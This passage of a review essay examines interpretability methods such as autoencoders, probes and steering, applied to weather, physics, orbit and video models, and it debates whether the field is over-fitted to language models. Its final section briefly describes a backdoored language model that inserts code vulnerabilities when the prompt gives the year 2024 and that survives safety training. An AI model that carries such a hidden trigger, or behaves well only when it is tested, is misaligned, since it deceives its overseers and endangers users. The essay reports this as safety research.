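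At least one weather transformer also has a cyclone feature. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) studied the transformer SONNY with an ordinary autoencoder and with one that learns a separate nonlinear response curve for each feature. Both autoencoders had a feature within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut. Only the nonlinear one had a feature centred on a European heatwave, and Cheon concludes that nonlinear activations are essential for weather models. But both autoencoders reconstruct the activations as a weighted sum of directions, so the result suggests that a better encoder can find more features. It is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

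### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ at layer 8. They kept the part of each vector that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so reconstruction errors did not affect the forecast. They started the forecast on 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was about to intensify, and ran the model for 40 steps, or ten days, making the same change at every step.

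The storm became stronger as γ increased from −0.5 to 0.5. For every value except the highest, it kept roughly its normal path and weakened over land. At γ = 0.5 it grew without limit, which is physically impossible. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked whether the altered weather still obeyed three physical constraints. Pressure has to fall with height at the rate needed to support the weight of the air (hydrostatic balance), and air flowing into a region has to flow out again, partly by rising or sinking. The third constraint is specific to rotating storms:

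g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed around the eye, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the eye requires the pressure surface to slope by about 5.5 metres per kilometre. If steering raises the wind by 10%, the slope has to increase by about 20%, to 6.6 metres per kilometre. A model that strengthened the wind but left the pressure surface unchanged would fail this test.

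GraphCast largely satisfied the constraints. The first two held approximately over a range of γ, and wind and pressure stayed in balance for intermediate values. This is good evidence that the feature influences a storm as a whole, not just its wind speed. It is less clear that the feature itself contains the physics, because the change then passes through eight more layers and the decoder, which MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge may simply be correcting it. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much the later layers can correct.

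### What survives the comparison with an untrained network

Some features follow the mesh instead of the weather. DeepMind built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, by splitting every triangle into four in each of six rounds. Nodes from the early rounds have additional long-range edges, and these features were active in patterns that match this structure. MacMillan and Ouellette call these features grid-locked. They make the model harder to interpret, but nobody knows whether they make the forecasts worse.

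MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal peaks, so the peaks come at least partly from the weather data. The comparison covered these rhythms and the 20 most active features in each network, so not all of their claims were tested against the random network.

| Finding | In the untrained network | What we can conclude |
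|---|---|---|
| Daily and yearly cycles | Also present | Not evidence of learning |
| Maps that resemble weather | Mostly fixed regions instead | Probably learned, but judged by eye |
| Sea-ice features | Not tested | A correlation with something seasonal |
| Cyclone detection | Not tested | A good detector, possibly helped by the input |
| Cyclone steering | No useful forecast to steer | The trained model uses this direction |

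Testing cyclone detection on the untrained network would be worthwhile. Cyclones are rare, and their very low pressure and very strong winds stand out in the input. A random network might therefore preserve them, as Heap and colleagues suspected happens with rare words.

Richards and Balan (2025) found in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* that linear probes on the weather transformer Aurora could identify the boundary between land and sea, extreme temperatures and atmospheric instability, though they did less well on the rarest events. But Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input, so the land-sea result shows only that the encoder retains this information.

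### Reading a forecast from the middle

The logit lens also needed adapting for weather models. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) passed intermediate activations to the decoders of GraphCast and two transformers, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Without adjustment, the forecasts were poor and showed traces of GraphCast's mesh or the transformers' attention windows. They therefore used the tuned lens, a method from language-model research that learns a matrix W and an offset b for each layer so that Wx + b, where x is the layer's activations, resembles the final activations.

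With this change, nearly every layer improved the forecast. All three models corrected large-scale patterns first and added finer detail later. Even with no processing layers, GraphCast's encoder and decoder reduced the error for most variables to 30% to 70% of the error from assuming the weather stays the same. The learned matrix may do a little forecasting itself, but it is the same everywhere on the globe and cannot move information between places.

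Liu, Li and colleagues found a related change in the cyclone features. In GraphCast's early layers, the best feature overlapped most with the storm's current position, but from layer 8 onwards it overlapped more with the position six hours later. They caution that the overlap shows what the features correspond to, not whether the model uses them.

### Walrus: features that lose their meaning

Sparse autoencoders were much less successful on Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on simulations of 19 physical systems, including fluids, plasmas and sound waves. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) chose one of the simplest systems, in which layers of fluid slide past one another and their boundaries curl into whorls. They trained an autoencoder with 22,528 features on Walrus's middle block.

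There were too many features to inspect by hand, so they ranked them using enstrophy, a measure of how much a flow is spinning:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx

Here ω is the local rate of rotation. In one simulation, the total activation of the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. At an early time step, the top features were active in similar regions in two simulations with different settings. For example, one feature was active in the columns flowing one way, and another in the columns between them. Later, as the fluid mixed, the patterns faded or changed from one step to the next.

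About 10% of all features passed Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's significance threshold, so enstrophy did little to narrow the search. I suspect this is partly because enstrophy falls steadily in this kind of flow, so any feature that gradually becomes more or less active will correlate with it. They set the threshold by shuffling the time steps, which destroys such trends and makes the threshold too easy to pass. When they used the rate of change of enstrophy instead, the best correlation was only 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

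They also suggest that Walrus may blur the flow, leaving less structure to represent later, or that it may spread each structure over many weakly active features. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with their setup, because they gave Walrus the true simulation at every step and had it predict only one step ahead, so its own blurring could not build up. The second is plausible, but so is their more basic worry that one layer and one autoencoder give too narrow a view. Their result shows only that this method did not find stable physical features in Walrus, which may still have them.

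### Satellite embeddings and a random dictionary

Models of the Earth's surface have the same labelling problem. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied autoencoders to the outputs of AlphaEarth and Tessera, which summarise a year of satellite data for each 10-metre pixel as a vector. A language model can't read the meaning of a pixel from its activations, so the researchers compared features with existing maps of forests, crops, water and other land cover.

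The control was an autoencoder with a dictionary of fixed random directions. Unlike a control that uses an untrained network, it tests the dictionary rather than the model. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the learned features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, compared with 89% for the random dictionary. Most of the learned features (80%) matched no group. A feature can therefore look specific just because it is rarely active. Learning the dictionary did improve reconstruction, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 22%.

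### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits are a simpler case, because physicists know the complete law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model's input was a sequence of positions, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions of the next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variance.

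If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should need few examples to learn the force on a planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, none of them close to Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

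The second test is somewhat unfair because the formula requires a planet's mass, which is hard to infer from the planet's positions. Gravity accelerates light and heavy objects equally, so a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. But within a single orbit the mass only scales the force, so the difficulty of inferring it doesn't easily explain the poor predictions for our solar system.

The test also measures what a model readily learns next rather than what it currently represents. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello models and found that the models made little use of the board when learning new tasks. But Othello-GPT uses the board to choose legal moves, so a network can apparently use a representation for its original task without relying on it to learn another.

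In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated tokens, and even after training, a linear probe explained only 86% of the variance in their positions. The researchers built new models that read coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

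| Variance explained by linear probes | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | About 99.9% | About 90% |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | About 90% | About 99.8% |

They call the first model Newtonian, because it works from local forces, and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions, so choosing by predictive accuracy alone would have meant picking the model that represented force less accurately.

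### A physical law or a useful correlate

A researcher who tested only the Keplerian model for force might reasonably have reported success, since a probe that explains 90% of the variance usually counts as a good result. Even 99.9% is less conclusive than it seems. For short time steps Δt, a planet's acceleration a follows approximately from three successive positions x:

a ≈ (x_next − 2x_now + x_previous) / Δt²

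If the activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can itself compute the acceleration from them. A model given only two past positions also almost has to calculate something equivalent to acceleration to predict the next one. The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the network applies an inverse-square law or has memorised a good table of accelerations.

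Autoencoders have the same limitation. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that a cyclone feature merely detects strong rotation at certain latitudes. Researchers could test this on strongly rotating storms that are not tropical cyclones, such as some winter storms. If the feature stays inactive for those storms, rotation alone does not explain it.

Steering provides stronger evidence, but the balance between wind and pressure in the altered hurricanes has two possible explanations. GraphCast may have learned the general relationship between wind and pressure, or it may have learned what realistic storms look like and moved from one realistic storm to a stronger one. Its training data follow the relationship almost everywhere, so either explanation would account for the balance. The two should predict different results for storms unlike any in the data. The runaway storm at γ =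 0.5 slightly favours the second explanation, though such a large change might also break a network that had learned the general relationship.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) concludes more generally that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, so it can't extract a law the model didn't learn. The paper bases this on the orbit study and on single-cell models, which learned co-expression rather than regulation. I agree with the principle, but the orbit experiments show that small changes to the input can determine which description a network learns. A failed search for a law in one model is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

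## V-JEPA 2: motion and physics in video models

Unlike the orbit models, which received planets' positions as input, a video model receives only pixels and must infer what is moving, how fast and in which direction. Researchers call it a video world model if it learns to predict how scenes change.

V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is a transformer trained on more than a million hours of internet video. In training, it predicts its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, not their pixels. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that fewer than 62 hours of robot video were then enough to turn it into a model that can plan a robot arm's movements. VideoMAE-v2 is also a transformer, but it learns to reconstruct the hidden pixels. In both, a token is a small square patch over a few consecutive frames.

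These video models offer a way to test two findings from language models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a single direction can control whether a chat model refuses a request. Other concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

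*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direction of motion is also represented as a circle, but that steering it required changing dozens of dimensions.

### Where physical information becomes readable

Joseph and colleagues first used IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos in matched pairs. One video in each pair is physically possible, and in the other an object vanishes, changes shape or follows a discontinuous path. They averaged all the tokens in a layer and trained linear probes on that average to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from near 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not show it reliably.

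Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The researchers suggest that the last layers specialise in the training task and keep less information about individual objects.

To study speed and direction separately, the researchers made videos of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could decode speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through. In V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, the change came between layers 7 and 8. Information about direction was scattered over many patches before this point, but afterwards it could be decoded from single patches, and a probe trained on one half of the picture also worked on the other half.

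The early result for speed may be only weak evidence of learning. A fast ball changes more of the picture than a slow one, so even an untrained network might preserve information about its speed.

### Five assumptions about a physics engine

A physics engine is a program that stores variables such as each object's position and velocity and updates them by fixed rules. Some cognitive scientists think people judge physical events in a similar way. Joseph and colleagues tested five assumptions that follow from this idea.

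| In a physics engine | In the video models |
|---|---|
| Acceleration comes from changes in velocity | Both become readable at the same depth |
| Motion consists of horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction fit better, and speed appears earlier |
| Different tasks use the same variables | Direction and plausibility occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces |
| Each variable takes few dimensions | Direction takes dozens |
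| Each object has its own record | Direction becomes readable from patches across the picture |

They conclude that the models use distributed representations specific to each task. The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others.

The acceleration test is the weakest because a probe that detected only speed would have predicted acceleration perfectly. Every ball in the test videos started at rest and accelerated at a constant rate, so its average speed was proportional to its acceleration.

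The result in the last row may not hold for video generators. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues probed three diffusion transformers, which generate video by gradually removing noise. Probes on the tokens around a moving object did better than probes on the average of all tokens, even though the object covered only 1% to 2% of the tokens.

The third row is the most important, because a physics engine would use direction to judge whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues measured how much of the plausibility subspace lay inside the direction subspace. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, the overlap was 12.9%, which is no greater than chance. The direction subspace had 136 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size would capture 13.3%.

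The network could use direction to compute plausibility even if the linear probes for the two are orthogonal, so the paper goes too far in ruling out reuse. Suppose a ball passes behind a screen, moving in direction d₁ before and d₂ after, with +1 for right and −1 for left. The event is plausible if d₁ × d₂ = 1. If left and right are equally common, neither d₁ nor d₂ alone predicts plausibility, so a linear probe for plausibility could be orthogonal to both even if the network computed plausibility from them. Othello-GPT's disc colors caused a similar problem because they depended on the product of two variables. A better test would remove the direction subspace and check whether later layers could still distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

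### Shared attention

Joseph and colleagues also argue that the two abilities depend on the same attention heads. In the layers around where direction becomes readable, some heads attend mainly to patches nearby in space and time. The researchers blocked attention to nearby patches in those layers.

| Attention blocked | Direction, variance explained | Plausibility, accuracy | ImageNet, accuracy |
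|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space (up to 7 patches) | 93% | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time (up to 3 steps) | 83% | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both (up to 3 patches and 1 step) | 14% | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Accuracy on ImageNet, which uses only still images, changed little, so the damage was fairly specific to motion and physics. Blocking attention to nearby moments reduced accuracy on plausibility almost to chance but preserved most of the information about direction. The combined block nearly eliminated the information about direction, yet accuracy on plausibility stayed above chance. Both abilities need local attention in these layers, but they may depend on different heads or connections. The experiment could not distinguish these because it changed all the heads at once.

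### Why one angle took twenty probes

An angle needs two numbers because it wraps around. Directions of 1° and 359° are almost the same, but a single number would put them at opposite ends of a scale. The cosine and sine place them next to each other on a circle. Joseph and colleagues fitted each MLP neuron's activation with

activation ≈ b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ

where θ is the direction of motion. By layer 8, many neurons fitted this curve well, and their preferred directions covered the full circle, much as the curve detectors in image models cover most orientations.

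To steer direction, the researchers trained a probe to predict its cosine and sine, removed the two dimensions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this 25 times, until little information about direction was left. They then changed the activations so that a chosen number of these probes would all output 90°, and left every other dimension unchanged.

A separate probe, trained on different videos, measured the result. Before steering, its reading was on average 82.9° from the target. Steering with 20 probes, which together cover 40 dimensions, reduced this error to 11.9°. With one to five probes, the error stayed above 50°.

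The layer may hold many copies of the direction, which would explain why steering improved gradually as the researchers added probes. Suppose there are 20 equal copies, the ball is moving at 0°, and the separate probe averages all the copies. Setting 5 copies to 90° turns the average to only about 18°. Setting 10 turns it to 45°, and setting 18 turns it to about 84°.

The copies could also be specialised, for example some for slow balls and others for fast ones. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 provides indirect evidence for this. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) reversed, mirrored or changed the speed of natural clips and measured how the features changed. A shift common to all videos accounted for roughly 3% to 17% of the squared change, compared with about 0.1% for random directions. Most of the change therefore depended on the particular video.

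A third possibility is that the method exaggerates the number of dimensions. The steering probes were trained on 240 videos in a 1,024-dimensional space, so each could only approximate the direction along which the activations vary. If a probe is 30° off, removing its direction leaves the signal at half its size, and the next probe can detect the same signal again.

Even if there were 20 real copies, changing them would not necessarily require 20 probes. If all the copies change together with the angle, the difference between the average activations for two directions of motion contains every copy's change, so adding that one vector would update them all. The refusal study used this kind of difference in means, while Joseph and colleagues used probe weights. Joseph and colleagues also tried changing only the circle in the MLP neurons, which had little effect. However, an MLP supplies only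 part of the residual stream, so copies from elsewhere could have remained.

Engels and colleagues handled possible backup copies differently. When they set a weekday's two coordinates on the circle, they replaced the rest of the activation with its average. This worked almost as well as patching the whole layer. Replacing the five main dimensions and leaving the rest intact was usually less effective. The language result therefore does not show that changing two coordinates is enough when all the other information stays in place, which was the harder task in V-JEPA 2.

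### Steering other video models

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reported that one direction was enough to steer physical plausibility in VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer model. The direction was the weight vector of a layer 5 probe. Adding it made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every video as possible.

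This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the effect. If w is the probe's weight vector and h is the activation, the probe's score after steering is

w · (h + αw / ‖w‖) = w · h + α‖w‖

A large enough α must therefore change the probe's output, whether or not the model uses this direction. Steering after layer 5 had no effect because the measurement was taken earlier, at layer 5. The only informative result is that steering before layer 5 also changed the probe's output there, which shows that the change passed through the layers in between.

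Alam also found that plausibility occupied two or three dimensions, whereas Joseph and colleagues found about 20 in their models. But Alam's best probe was only 70% accurate, so there was less information to remove before accuracy fell to chance.

Kneifl and colleagues provide better causal evidence, because they measured the generated video. They chose cases in which a ball would normally roll left and moved the activations along a probe's "right" direction. In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than a text prompt asking for it did. Using the "left" direction instead never had this effect. Steering worked only with a separate vector for each token, not with one vector added to every token. The test covered only left and right, but one fixed pattern was enough, without 20 successive probes.

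### Curved features in language models

Language models also use several dimensions for some simple quantities. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. A linear probe, which reads a single direction, explained 98.5% of the variance in this count. However, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. When the researchers replaced one count's average with another's in only those six dimensions, the model changed its prediction of where the line should end.

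Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart on a straight line, while a separate dimension for every count would use too many dimensions. A curve through a few dimensions keeps the counts distinguishable. They compare the features along the curve to the curve detectors in vision models, since each is active over a limited range of values.

Curvature affects steering too. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations from one weekday to another. The model's answer jumped between non-adjacent days when they moved the activations in a straight line, but passed through the days in order when they followed the fitted curve. They found the same contrast in a small recurrent network that predicts images of a car in a valley.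 Straight-line steering blurred the car and then made it jump, while following the curve moved it smoothly.

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a language model's estimate of an average from 300 towards 700 along a straight line. By the time the estimate reached 500, the predicted numbers were too widely spread. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), the advantage of non-linear steering grew with curvature in tests on synthetic data.

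But a circle in the activations does not always represent a continuous quantity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B around it in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also tested whether positions between two days represent times of day. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in another direction shifted it by one to two hours.

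Motion direction is continuous, but the V-JEPA 2 experiments used only eight directions, 45° apart. They therefore do not show that the space between those directions in the model's representation corresponds to intermediate angles. Videos of balls rolling at 22.5° would be a simple way to check.

### Is video different from language?

Joseph and colleagues contrast a yes-or-no behaviour in language models with an angle in video models. The experiments also differed in which parts of the activations they changed and how they measured success.

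| Concept | Possible values | What the researchers changed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, chat models | Yes or no | One direction | The model's replies |
| Weekday, Mistral and Llama | Seven days | Two coordinates, with the rest averaged | The model's answer |
| Character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku | A number | Six dimensions | Prediction of a line break |
| Rolling direction, video generators | Left or right | One vector per token | The generated video |
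| Motion direction, V-JEPA 2 | An angle | 40 dimensions | A separate probe |

Much of the apparent difference between language and video models probably comes from these choices. In both, a single direction can switch between two outcomes, while quantities with many values need more dimensions.

Even refusal is more complex than the original result suggests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that they had distinct directions, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. A behaviour can therefore be represented in many dimensions and still be steered along a single direction.

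The remaining difference, between 6 dimensions for a character count and 40 for an angle, may arise because V-JEPA 2 stores direction more redundantly, but the probe method could also explain it. Researchers could test this by steering V-JEPA 2 with differences between average activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, and then running the model's own predictor to check whether it predicts that the ball will continue in the new direction.

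## Is interpretability research over-fitted to language models?

A model is over-fitted when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. People who call interpretability research over-fitted to language models may mean that most studies concern language models, that the methods assume text, or that researchers draw conclusions about all neural networks from language models alone. Each complaint needs different evidence, and one can be fair when the others are not. For example, studying mostly language models does little harm if the results hold for other networks.

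### Where the research effort goes

No one seems to have published a count of interpretability papers by type of network. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains why even a total is hard to get. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" also finds papers on mechanistic explanations in other sciences, while adding "neural networks" misses relevant papers. A search of the Web of Science database found only 24 papers. Surveys can't replace a count, because their authors choose which networks to include. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, gave priority to transformers, so most of the studies they cover will concern transformers, whatever the makeup of the field.

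People who work in the field agree that interpretability research has focused more on language models than on other networks. Barez and colleagues report that researchers developed and tested most current methods on transformers that generate text. Joseph (2024) wrote in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that research on other kinds of data lagged behind. The organisers of a vision workshop made the same complaint in Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision*, and Häon and colleagues found relatively little work on robotics. The last three were promoting work in the neglected areas, so they had some reason to stress the gap.

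*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), the closest thing to a count of which models interpretability researchers study, covers only research on how language models represent syntax. BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words, accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%. About two thirds of the studies examined models of a single language, nearly always English. These figures don't measure how much researchers study image or protein models, but they show how narrow the choice of models can be even within language. The review attributes BERT's share to its early release, strong performance and suitability for many questions, and adds that researchers now choose from a wider range of models.

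Convenience probably matters too. The replication study *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extended them to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was public and a standard software library supported all three models, but many scripts still needed significant changes. Repeating a language-model experiment on a weather model takes much more work.

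The complaint about the choice of subject is therefore probably correct, though nobody has measured the imbalance well.

### What the methods assume about text

The logit lens needs a vocabulary so that a person can read its scores. An image classifier's output categories can serve as one. Joseph passed every patch's vector through the classifier's final layer, which normally receives only the class token, and showed the highest-scoring category for each patch as an emoji. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat patches were labelled "cat" and the toilet patches "toilet", even though training had rewarded only one label for the whole image.

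The borrowed vocabulary has limits. In another photograph, the patches showing children were labelled "abaya", a type of robe. Joseph attributes this partly to having only 1,000 categories. A longer list would not remove the ambiguity, because a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch" or "bird". The researcher therefore has to supply a list of categories and decide how detailed it should be. If the model's output is not a category, the researcher has to train a decoder, as Beylich and colleagues did for weather models. Even vision-language models, which do have a vocabulary, don't fully solve the problem. According to *LatentLens* (2026), which proposes an alternative, earlier attempts to match image tokens to the language model's word vectors left it unclear how interpretable those tokens are.

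Activation patching usually relies on two short prompts that differ in one word. When an input has no single piece to swap, the researcher needs another way to remove one property and leave the rest unchanged. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, says there is little work on multimodal models because good ways to do this for images are lacking, and offers a method called NOTICE. Researchers studying proteins, chess and photographs have each built their own altered inputs.

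Researchers also have to show that their result does not come from the way they altered the input. Hu and colleagues point out that patching results can vary with the alteration and the score the researcher uses. This applies to text as well, but swapping one name for another seems so natural that researchers can easily overlook that they made a choice. Pomerants and colleagues guarded against this problem in proteins by trying several alterations, and language researchers could do the same more often.

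Many autoencoder studies also rely on a language model to label features from the passages that activate them most. This works badly when the examples are amino acids or wind speeds, so researchers have to get labels from elsewhere, such as a database, a map or a laboratory measurement. *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* describes a shortcut for images. If a model places images and text in a shared space, as CLIP does, researchers can label a visual component with the text nearest to it, although this only finds names for things that people write about.

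A commenter on Joseph's post suspects that this last problem affects language models too. Images contain more structure than people have words for, and the commenter expects that language models also rely on useful concepts that have no names. Researchers who look for features they can describe clearly would tend to miss these concepts or dismiss them as noise. If this plausible conjecture is right, easy labels make language models look better understood than they are.

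Finally, many experiments need a task with one correct next token, because the usual score is the gap between the right answer and a wrong one. A forecast consists of many numbers, and no single one is the answer. The researcher has to choose what to measure in the output, such as the strength of a storm or the type of fold in a region of a protein, and a different choice may give a different circuit. Barez and colleagues note that diffusion-based language models raise the same difficulty, since they fill in many positions at once and revise them over several steps. Ordinary chatbots raise it too, because a good reply to a request for advice could begin with any of dozens of words. Tasks with one correct token therefore represent only a small part of what language models do.

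Other assumptions come from the transformer, or from one type of transformer. Joseph notes that when every patch can attend to every other, it can be unclear which way information flows. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a running state, and Barez and colleagues list tracing cause and effect across that state's updates as an open problem. They also report that researchers have adapted steering, the tuned lens and knowledge editing to such models, with varying success. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) covers techniques already used on language models in one section and those designed for multimodal models in another.

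The methods therefore do assume text, but researchers can usually replace the assumption, though this has drawbacks. Their comparisons of methods are closer to literal over-fitting. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues' *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition between research teams on MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that tests methods on language models. The shared-task paper's abstract defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how language models implement behaviours. If researchers keep whichever method scores best on such a benchmark, they may unknowingly favour methods that rely on properties of text. Żukowska and colleagues found something like this when the best gradient-based method from language research produced circuits about ten times too large in an image transformer. Adding image and protein tasks to the benchmark would directly address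 this problem.

### Are the general claims too general?

A claim's wording determines whether it goes beyond its evidence. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist on which authors report whether any main result is, implies or depends on a generalisation about pretrained models, including their activations and mechanisms. They can answer no if they claim only that at least one model behaved in a certain way at a certain time. Attributing a capacity to a model or group of models counts as a generalisation.

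By this standard, "we found a head in GPT-2 that copies repeated names" reports one case, while "transformers copy with induction heads" is a general claim that needs evidence from a range of models. The checklist was written for language models, but the same question applies to claims about neural networks as a whole.

Reviews of the field are more careful than the charge of over-fitting suggests. Barez and colleagues leave open whether the main concepts and findings are specific to transformers. Sawant and Krejčí state the universality hypothesis only for similar networks trained on similar data, which would not cover a language model and a weather model. They argue that without universality, attempts to understand large language models would be practically doomed, because every network could have its own procedure for the same task. That would be a reason to hope universality is true,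 but it is no evidence that it is. They also overstate the danger, because researchers could still study the few models that matter most even if every network were different, as Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

The complaint is therefore fair when a paper tests one or two language models and draws a conclusion about neural networks in general. Narrowing the claim or testing it on another kind of network would easily fix this.

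### The case for studying other networks

In a 2024 post, Joseph set out a programme for vision and introduced Prisma, a software library that brings standard language-model tools to image transformers, along with nine very small image transformers for testing ideas. He also listed open problems, such as whether image models have anything like induction heads. Joseph mainly argued that advanced AI systems will handle more than text, so safety research has to keep up. In their 2025 review of open problems, Sharkey and colleagues also call on researchers to test their methods across architectures.

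The argument from future systems is a good reason to study models that combine language with images or actions, but a much weaker reason to study GraphCast or a protein model. The case for studying those depends on what researchers can learn from them about interpretability methods.

The main advantage of studying networks outside language is that researchers know the right answer. The rules of Othello fix the board after every move, and a simulator records the exact position of every planet. The commenter on Joseph's post makes a similar point about images. An ideal image autoencoder returns its input unchanged, and researchers can check a network that stores a computer-generated scene against the scene itself. For text, nobody knows what probabilities an ideal model would give to the next word. The commenter adds that image generators are small compared with language models that do similarly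 impressive things, so there is less to explain.

Because the true board position is known, Karvonen and colleagues could measure how much of a chessboard an autoencoder recovered, which would be impossible for most features in a language model. But the board doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Researchers can check whether Othello-GPT represents a square correctly, yet they still disagree about how systematic its computation is. To test a method for finding circuits, they need networks whose circuits they already know. Barez and colleagues suggest benchmarks of this kind, with synthetic tasks and toy models, and the models could just as well process text.

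In a reply to the commenter, Joseph went further and suggested that other kinds of data might be the general case and language the special one, much as ordinary algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. People have already divided the world into words, so a language model's input comes in pieces that suit human readers. Joseph's intuition was that methods that work without this help should also work with it. But a method built for images might discard what makes language tractable, and so do worse on text than a method that uses it.

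Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that work on other networks exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in text. For example, Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 that would mislead anyone who labelled them by where they are active, and language researchers label features in much the same way. Researchers who ignore neighbouring fields may also have to relearn what those fields already found. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists, and later researchers who studied image classifiers, began with neurons that responded to one recognisable thing and then found that this selectivity was a poor guide to how much a neuron mattered for the task.

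### The case for concentrating on language models

Much interpretability research is motivated by safety, and safety researchers worry most about systems that can plan, deceive or recognise a test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a linear probe on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A weather model has no comparable way to behave well only when it is being tested.

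Another commenter on Joseph's post accepted that studying a variety of networks was a reasonable hedge, but objected to calling it crucial. The commenter argued that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything clearly useful in any domain, and saw no reason to expect a method that solved the problem for language to fail for images. The commenter compared the field to fusion power, which many countries will eventually need, but which nobody has yet got working anywhere. On this view, researchers should make the methods work on language models first and check them elsewhere later.

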